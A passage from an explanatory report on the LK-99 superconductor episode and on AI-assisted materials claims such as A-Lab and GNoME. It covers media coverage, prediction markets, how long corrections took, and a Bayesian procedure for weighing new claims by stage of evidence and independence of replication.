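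Scientists' jokes could add to the confusion. Sinéad Griffin posted her calculation of LK-99's flat bands with an animation of Barack Obama dropping a microphone, which many people took to mean that she had proved the material was a superconductor. She later explained that her paper neither proved this nor provided evidence for it.

Axios' *Scientists race to replicate high-stakes claim of a new superconductor*, from 4 August, shows how difficult it was to summarise all this fairly. It mentioned the failed replications and experts' scepticism, but also reported that a handful of groups had replicated "a magnetic property of superconductivity", which made a tilting flake sound like partial confirmation. The only person Axios quoted was Andrew Cote, an engineer following the story on social media. He said the evidence was inconclusive but called LK-99 "a really interesting new material" at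 the very least.

Share prices also moved. Shares in Sunam, a South Korean maker of superconducting wire, rose by the stock exchange's daily limit of 30 per cent more than once, although the company said it had never worked with the Quantum Energy Research Centre, the firm behind LK-99. Shares in Chinese companies with some link to superconductors also jumped, and several of these companies told investors they had nothing to do with the material. The buyers were betting on companies that might not have profited even if LK-99 had worked. In the second week of August, a physics centre at the University of Maryland declared on social media that "the game is over", and the Korean shares fell sharply.

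### The prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar costs 40 cents, the price implies a chance of about 40 per cent. Supporters hope that such prices combine what many people know, because anyone with better information can make money by correcting them.

For LK-99, prices on the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi reached the 40s to 50s. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023) argues that these prices followed publicity rather than expert opinion. The blog's author, who made 30 dollars on Kalshi by betting against LK-99, reports that the best physicists he knew were very sceptical throughout. On Manifold, which used play money, the largest bets against LK-99 came from people with strong forecasting records, while none of the largest bets in favour did.

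This evidence is suggestive, but one failure cannot show that 40 per cent was too high, because events with a 40 per cent chance fail to happen six times in ten. Astral Codex Ten suggests that another forecasting site, Metaculus, had a lower figure because its question required the first replication attempt to succeed, while any successful replication would count elsewhere. With dozens of laboratories working in haste, the chance that somebody would report a success was higher than the chance that LK-99 was a superconductor.

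In his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel pointed out that the LK-99 market had more trading than an earlier one about a *Nature* paper on superconductivity, but gave a worse prediction. He argued that if prices become less accurate as more people join, a bigger market will not necessarily help.

A Manifold employee replied in the comments, agreeing that the market had been consistently too optimistic and that newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week. But the experienced traders had held the price down. About twice as many people had bet for LK-99 as against it, yet the price stayed well below 40 per cent. In a simple betting pool, a price of 40 per cent means that $40 is on "yes" for every $60 on "no". With two "yes" bettors for each "no" bettor, the average sceptic would have staked three times as much as the average optimist ($60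 against $20). The optimists also lost their money, which should leave them with less influence next time.

Another commenter thought hindsight made the case look too clear, arguing that laboratories all over China would not have raced to make LK-99 unless many experts had found it plausible. But the rush does not show that, because a cheap test with an enormous possible reward is worth doing even if the chance of success is one in a hundred.

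The sceptics seem right about LK-99, since even an employee of the prediction market conceded their main point. It is less clear that larger markets would repeat the mistake. According to a later edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, monthly trading on prediction markets has grown from millions of dollars to billions, but sport accounts for 81 per cent of trading on Kalshi and 37 per cent on Polymarket. Much of the extra money is therefore not correcting prices on scientific questions. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that researchers still question the markets' accuracy.

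### Whether the rush helped

The publicity was arguably useful to science. Almost no one had checked the team's earlier paper in a Korean-language journal. Once the preprints became famous, other laboratories refuted the claim and explained most of the measurements. Djurek's claim about a silver–lead oxide, which never attracted a comparable effort, has remained unsettled since 1990. The public also saw failed experiments, which journals rarely show, as they happened.

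The rush also had drawbacks. Dozens of groups spent weeks on nearly the same experiment, and some posted results before they had pure samples. Hou and colleagues' report of apparent zero resistance at 110 K kept hopes alive for days. People who bought shares at the peak lost money.

Most of the decisive work came from professional laboratories with furnaces, magnetometers and, in Stuttgart, a way to grow single crystals. The live streams got more people interested in the question but did little to answer it. On balance the rush probably helped, mainly because the experiment was cheap, whereas the same enthusiasm for a hydride at 260 GPa would have produced a lot of comment but very few measurements.

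### How long corrections took

On 16 August 2023, 25 days after the first LK-99 preprint, *Nature*'s news section reported that researchers had solved the mystery. The A-Lab paper took almost 26 months to correct, although Robert Palgrave had raised the main problems with its results within days. The first period is how long specialists took to reach broad agreement, while the second is how long a journal took to change a published article.

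| Claim | First serious doubts | Outcome | Time from announcement to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LK-99 | Within days | Broad agreement that it does not superconduct | 25 days |
| Toner-Rodgers's study of AI in a laboratory | About two months | MIT disowned the paper | About six months |
| Dias's lutetium hydride | Within weeks | Retraction | Eight months |
| Dias's carbonaceous sulphur hydride | Within a year | Retraction | Almost two years |
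| A-Lab | Within days | Correction | Almost 26 months |
| GNoME | Within five months | Still disputed; no correction found | Three years so far (November 2023 to December 2026) |

The difficulty of checking explains much of the difference, as it does for superconductor claims in general. LK-99 needed only common powders and a furnace, and Dias's lutetium hydride needed only 1 GPa of pressure, but few laboratories could reach the 267 GPa that his earlier material required.

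Critics can also check a claim without a sample if they have the data. Palgrave could examine the A-Lab's X-ray patterns in the published paper. The case against Dias's 2020 claim became much stronger once the raw magnetic data were available. In Toner-Rodgers's case, outsiders had neither the data nor the name of the company. The Korean team's refusal to hand over its original pieces of LK-99 hardly slowed the correction, because the recipe was public.

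The A-Lab's claim to have made "novel" materials shows how vague wording can help a claim survive good evidence against it. A material either superconducts at 400 K or it doesn't, so LK-99's proponents had little room to reinterpret their claim. "Novel" was easier to defend, and the Berkeley team eventually said it had meant new to its own prediction platform. DeepMind has even more room with "discovered" and "stable". If a chemist fails to make a GNoME crystal, the company can fairly answer that it predicted the crystal's low energy, not how to make it.

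GNoME's list of 381,000 crystals is too long to check in full. The A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days, and at that rate the whole list would take about 310 years. But a random sample of 100 would take about a month, so the list's length is a poor reason for having no experimental success rate after three years.

Formal procedures add further delay. Physicists could reject LK-99 on their own, but before correcting or retracting a paper, a journal has to hear from the authors, find independent reviewers and decide what the evidence justifies. Dias contested both of his *Nature* retractions. The A-Lab team's reanalysis also took time, but it produced a much more informative correction than a quick retraction would have.

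A correction may not reach the people who read the original claim. *Nature* reduced the A-Lab's total to 36 compounds and removed "novel" from the paper's title. Seven months later, in August 2026, Zimubang told its readers that the laboratory had made more than 40 new materials.

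## How to judge a new claim

Corrections often come months or years after an announcement, so most people have to judge a claim on the day they hear it. They can do much of this without checking the physics:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the material, what someone did with it, and the temperature and pressure.
2. Find the highest stage that the evidence reaches: proposed, computed stable, made and identified, property measured, independently reproduced, or useful.
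3. Ask the questions that belong to that stage.
4. Estimate how likely the claim was before the evidence arrived, and how far the evidence should change that.
5. Rewrite the headline so that it claims only the stage reached.

The first step is sometimes enough. Aalto University's announcement becomes "physicists made two metals that superconduct below about 1 K at ambient pressure", which is clearly not a claim of room-temperature superconductivity. An announcement that leaves out the temperature or the pressure is a reason to look for the paper.

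### Questions for each stage

Readers judging a list of predicted crystals need to know how many different compounds it contains. The count should exclude duplicates and come with an estimate of how many of the crystals would really be disordered. A reader with a periodic table can roughly check for disorder by picking a few formulas at random and looking for pairs of similar metals that might share positions, such as two rare earths or zirconium and hafnium.

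The next question is what the developers compared the list with, because a compound can be missing from a database and still be well known. When Li and colleagues used ElementsClaw to search the literature, 66 of the 158 superconductors they confirmed were missing from the standard database of superconductor structures. The best evidence for a list would be an attempt to make a random sample of its compounds, with the failures reported.

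Judging a claim to have made a compound requires knowing who identified it and how. A good fit to an X-ray pattern means little unless the team also tried to fit the known compounds with the same elements. A separate measurement of composition helps, as does involving an expert who had no part in the prediction.

A claim of superconductivity should show zero resistance and a strong magnetic signal in the same piece of material, at the same temperature, and both should shift as a magnetic field increases. The raw data should be public, including any background the team subtracted. *On magnetic field screening and trapping in hydrogen-rich high-temperature superconductors* (2023), a critique of the hydride evidence, shows with invented data that subtracting a different but equally plausible straight line can make a supposed superconducting signal disappear.

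Between October 2022 and May 2023, the same critics sent ten emails asking about the measurements, and they called the missing data "a big red flag". Missing data are a good reason to withhold judgement, but they do not show that a result is wrong. The experimenters later released raw data that support their case.

Finally, ask whether the team has sent samples to other laboratories, which could quickly catch a faulty instrument or a badly placed contact.

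### From evidence to a probability

An extraordinary claim can remain unlikely even when there is good evidence for it. Suppose 1 per cent of claims like the new one are true, and the evidence is 20 times more likely to appear if a claim is true than if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 10 are true and 990 are false. If the evidence appears for all 10 true claims, it also appears for about 50 of the false ones (990 / 20). So about 60 claims have the evidence, and only 10 of them, or about 17 per cent, are true.

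The general rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and become 20 to 99, which is again a probability of 20/119, or 17 per cent. The starting probability is called the prior.

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its full amount only if it could not have gone wrong for the same reason as the first. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* lists five main pieces of evidence for the original claim: the video, a large magnetic susceptibility, a magnetic transition near 400 K, a drop in resistance, and jumps in voltage. Copper sulphide alone produced the last three. If each piece was 20 times more likely with superconductivity than without it, treating all five as independent would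 have raised a 1 per cent prior above 99.99 per cent. Counting the three that copper sulphide produced as one piece would have multiplied the odds by 20 only once for all three.

Counting papers can cause the same mistake. One project in *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon* (2024) used language models to assess the literature on LK-99 and update the probability that the claim was true. It counted roughly 160 works about the material. Many of them used the same recipe or repeated the same calculation, so they amounted to far fewer than 160 independent tests.

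### What a replication adds

Suppose a second laboratory now reports the same result. The less likely that laboratory was to see a false signal too, the more its report raises the 17 per cent probability reached above. The chances of a false signal in this table are assumed, as is a 100 per cent chance that a true superconductor passes.

| What the second laboratory did | Chance of a positive result if the claim is false | Probability afterwards |
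|---|---|---|
| Made its own sample in a different way and used a different test | 5% | 80% |
| Followed the same recipe and used the same test | 50% | 29% |
| Tested the original sample again | 80% | 20% |

An independent replication is therefore far stronger evidence than a repeat of the same recipe. *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) shows that copying a recipe can easily reproduce its faults. An Indian team made LK-99 and a version with nickel, and found the same copper sulphide in its samples as in the Korean ones. The team saw no superconductivity, but if it had measured only a sharp drop in resistance, its result could have seemed to confirm the claim.

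Replications by connected groups are also weaker evidence than the same number by independent groups. *What Tc Tells* (Geballe, Hammond and Wu, 2014) describes a cuprate containing molybdenum that researchers in Japan and Finland had made three times over a decade, always with a high Tc. The syntheses were separate, but they came from one circle of collaborators, and nobody else had repeated them. Later measurements of heat capacity and magnetism were a better reason for confidence than a fourth synthesis by the same people, because they showed that most of the material superconducted.

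*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that reports of a replication state what was different, such as the institution, instrument, protocol or analysis, and not only how many groups agreed. It also helps readers to check for these differences when judging a claim. Boebinger and colleagues, defending the hydrides, also require agreement between different groups before believing any new phenomenon.

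A failed replication counts for less when the material is hard to make. Suppose a competent laboratory would confirm a true claim about a simple ceramic 80 per cent of the time, and would fail to confirm a false one 95 per cent of the time. One failure then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 17 to 4 per cent. For a hydride that forms in only a quarter of attempts, a failure lowers it only to 14 per cent. Tests can also miss a real superconductor because the sample is impure. According to Geballe and colleagues, molybdenum seemed not to superconduct until researchers removed an iron impurity of about 0.01 per cent. The purified metal had a Tc of 0.9 K.

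### Choosing the prior

A reader should estimate the prior probability that a new claim is true from the record of similar claims, before looking at the new evidence. If 50 earlier claims of the same kind had all failed, a common rule of thumb would be to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, giving a prior of 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. This avoids a prior of zero, which no evidence could change.

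Deciding which earlier claims are similar to a new one takes judgement. LK-99 belonged with other claims of room-temperature superconductivity at ambient pressure, none of which has been confirmed. The ElementsClaw compounds belong with ordinary metals that superconduct at a few kelvin, which are common. In the project's literature search, 16 per cent of the crystals were superconductors even in the group with the lowest predicted Tc. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if a material superconducts than if it does not would raise that prior to 79 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the claim that started at 1 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to accept a claim of superconductivity at 6 K in an alloy on evidence that would be too weak for a claim of 400 K in a ceramic.

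When people disagree about the prior, they can try several. The same evidence raises a prior of 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent and a prior of 5 per cent to 51 per cent. If the verdict depends that much on the starting point, the evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Three independent results of the same strength would raise the two priors to 89 and 99.8 per cent, and the disagreement would hardly matter.

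One objection to a strict prior is that scepticism slowed acceptance of the cuprates. Chu (2017), in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston*, says that physicists at first overlooked Bednorz and Müller's paper because there had been so many false alarms. According to *Nonlinearities in Microwave Superconductivity* (2012), the pair's talks in Germany in autumn 1986 drew almost no response until the Tokyo group confirmed the result.

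The delay was short, however. Chu read the paper on 8 November, and the Houston group had reproduced the result by Thanksgiving, less than three weeks later. In the first week of December, Kitazawa announced the Tokyo confirmation at a meeting in Boston. The theorist Philip Anderson recalls in *Personal history of my engagement with cuprate superconductivity, 1986-2010* (2010) that the announcement surprised everyone. Someone who first gave the claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and multiplied the odds by 20 for the original paper and again for each confirmation, would have reached 17 per cent after the paper, 80 per cent after Houston and 99 per cent after Tokyo. These figures are a little high because the confirmations were not fully independent, but even a strict sceptic could have been convinced by Christmas.

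Physicists accepted the next cuprate more readily. *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2015), an account from the Houston group, says that they accepted superconductivity at 90 K because laboratories around the world quickly duplicated it. The Houston researchers had seen signs of superconductivity above 70 K as early as 25 November 1986, but only sporadically and in mixed samples, so they kept working until they had a stable transition at 93 K.

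The objection is more serious if a low prior stops people from running the test. Geballe and colleagues argue that unexplained reports deserve attention because a few may be real. A low prior is unlikely to stop anyone from testing a ceramic as cheap to make as LK-99. But few laboratories can make the high-pressure hydrides, so scepticism could delay a true discovery among them by years.

### A pre-registered physics test

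A calculation can also help decide which candidates are worth making. *Generating is not discovering*, which Reinaldo Inácio of the Brazilian company BITA posted in September 2026, proposes a test for superconductors suggested by AI. Inácio wrote down the expected answers and pass marks before running each calculation, a practice called pre-registration. This makes it harder to adjust the standard after seeing the result.

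The test looks for pairing caused by magnetic interactions between electrons, a leading explanation for the cuprates and for some iron compounds. It has seven stages:

1. Compute the crystal's electronic structure with DFT, with a correction for electrons that repel one another strongly.
2. Build a simpler model of the most important electrons and check that it reproduces the DFT result.
3. Calculate how strongly the electrons respond to a magnetic disturbance.
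4. Calculate whether that response could bind electrons into pairs, and how strongly.
5. Classify how the pairing changes with the direction in which the electrons move, but only if repeated runs agree.
6. Estimate whether the material could be made into wire.
7. Write a report that tells experimenters what to measure and what would refute the prediction.

The fifth stage affects the sixth. In yttrium barium copper oxide, the pairing changes sign with direction, and the current drops sharply where two misaligned crystal grains meet. Manufacturers therefore have to deposit the material on tape as an aligned coating. Tape for the magnets of a compact fusion reactor costs about 300 dollars per metre for each thousand amps it carries, and the target is about 10 dollars.

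Inácio calibrated the test on six known superconductors. Vibrations cause the pairing in niobium, niobium–tin and magnesium diboride, so the test should rule out magnetism as the cause in those three. The others were an iron arsenide and two cuprates, each with a known or widely accepted type of pairing. The test gave the expected answer for all six, but only after Inácio made two corrections because early results looked wrong, so he calls this a calibration rather than a blind test.

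The negative control was the ruthenium arsenide SrRu2As2. Its atoms are arranged like those of the iron compound, but it does not superconduct above 1.8 K. Inácio had specified two runs and required both to give a low pairing strength.

| Run | Iron compound | Ruthenium compound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion set at 95% of each material's own magnetic instability | 0.096 | 0.110 | Failed |
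| Repulsion set on a common physical scale | 0.096 | 0.0007 or less | Passed |

Inácio argues that the second run is the fairer comparison because the first applies a much stronger repulsion to the ruthenium compound. The argument is plausible, and he had noted this possible problem beforehand. But the control failed under the rule he had written, and he acknowledges that he chose between the runs after seeing the results. Without pre-registration, readers might have seen only the run that passed.

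He then used MatterGen to generate 1,248 structures in 13 chemical systems related to known superconductors.

| Filter | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 1,248 |
| Within 0.03 electronvolts per atom of the hull | 73 |
| Absent from two large databases | 12 |
| Different from one another | 10 |
| Containing a pattern of atoms linked to this kind of pairing | 0 |

The most promising of the ten, SrLa2Cu2O6, was missing from the databases but has a structure chemists already knew. It belongs to a family of materials that superconduct only after chemists add calcium and heat them in high-pressure oxygen.

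These filters eliminated every candidate before the main calculation, so the zero is better evidence about MatterGen's output in a few chemical families than about the seven-stage test. The test also correctly finds no magnetic pairing in niobium, but niobium is still a superconductor. A negative result therefore cannot rule out superconductivity caused by vibrations, the kind that the Grokene calculation assumes and that nearly all the AI searches so far have looked for.

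The method also ignores disorder. One person ran all the calculations, and nobody has yet made a material chosen with it. Inácio has sealed a prediction for iron selenide as a first blind test, and he proposes to run the method on eleven public lists of AI candidates. Two of those lists contain supposed room-temperature superconductors that he expects any sound test to reject. All the computing so far has cost under 200 dollars, so other groups could easily check the work.

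### Wording that matches the evidence

Several proposals from 2026 would tie an announcement's wording to the evidence behind it. The most detailed, *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Hongmin Li, 2026), sets out seven levels of claim.

| Level | What researchers may say | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI proposed a candidate | A plausible idea that fits the literature |
| 1 | A model or simulation supports it | Calculations checked against simpler methods |
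| 2 | Our experiment supports it | Controls and statistics |
| 3 | Independent evidence supports it | Another laboratory or data set |
| 4 | We know the cause | Experiments that change the suspected cause |
| 5 | It holds generally, within stated limits | Repetition under varied conditions |
| 6 | It is ready for a use | Tests of safety, performance and practical limits |

Hongmin Li thinks that most evidence from AI science systems is around levels 1 to 3, while public statements tend towards levels 4 to 6. For each claim, he also wants researchers to name a stronger one that the evidence does not support. DeepMind, for example, could have written that its calculations support the stability of 381,000 crystals but do not show that anyone can make them. The rule would also cover titles, figures and press releases, because a headline can imply more than any sentence in the paper.

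The levels do not fit superconductors perfectly. The cuprates would stay below level 4 because their mechanism is still disputed, yet companies sell cuprate tape. Hongmin Li says each field should adapt the levels. Materials researchers could reasonably treat knowledge of the mechanism as a separate question.

*Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) similarly distinguishes between materials that are "novel" in structure, in physical behaviour or in practical use. An announcement should specify which of these is new. AI has made strong progress on new structures but little on new behaviour or uses, mainly because experimental data are scarce.

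*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* suggests measuring exaggeration with an overclaim rate:

overclaim rate = claims presented as confirmed but lacking independent confirmation / all claims presented as confirmed

The share of reported successes that remain unconfirmed depends on what counts as confirmation. The A-Lab's reanalysis left 4 of 40 inconclusive, or 10 per cent. But the reanalysis used the original X-ray patterns, and the review requires a different kind of measurement, so by the review's standard the share could be close to 100 per cent. The review sensibly recommends defining success before an experimental campaign begins.

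### The procedure applied to five claims

| Claim | Stage claimed | Stage shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LK-99 | Property measured: superconductivity up to at least 400 K | Made and identified | Any sample that superconducts; pure crystals are insulators |
| GNoME | "Discovery" of 2.2 million crystals, 381,000 of them stable | Computed stable for the 381,000; made for 736, by other people | A random sample that chemists have tried to make, and a check for disorder |
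| A-Lab | Made and identified: 41 novel compounds | Made and identified for 36 by the team's own count, mostly known compounds or close relatives | Measurements of composition, and proof of novelty for the few compounds without earlier reports |
| ElementsClaw | Property measured for four compounds; 68,000 more candidates | Property measured, by one team | Reproduction elsewhere, and tests of a random sample of the 68,000 |
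| Grokene | Computed stable, with a predicted Tc above 300 K | Proposed | An energy above the hull, a sample and any measurement |

Grokene is at the lowest stage because DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding don't report its energy above the hull. They report a negative formation energy, which means that the material should have a lower energy than its separate ingredients. They also simulated the atoms' motion for up to 50 trillionths of a second without seeing the structure fall apart, but a material can survive that long and still decompose within a day.

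The ElementsClaw claim would be the easiest to advance. Li and colleagues made Hf21Re25 by arc melting, a standard technique, and their best compound, Zr3ScRe8, loses all its resistance at 6.0 K, which is warmer than liquid helium. Many university laboratories have the equipment to repeat both the arc melting and the resistance measurement.
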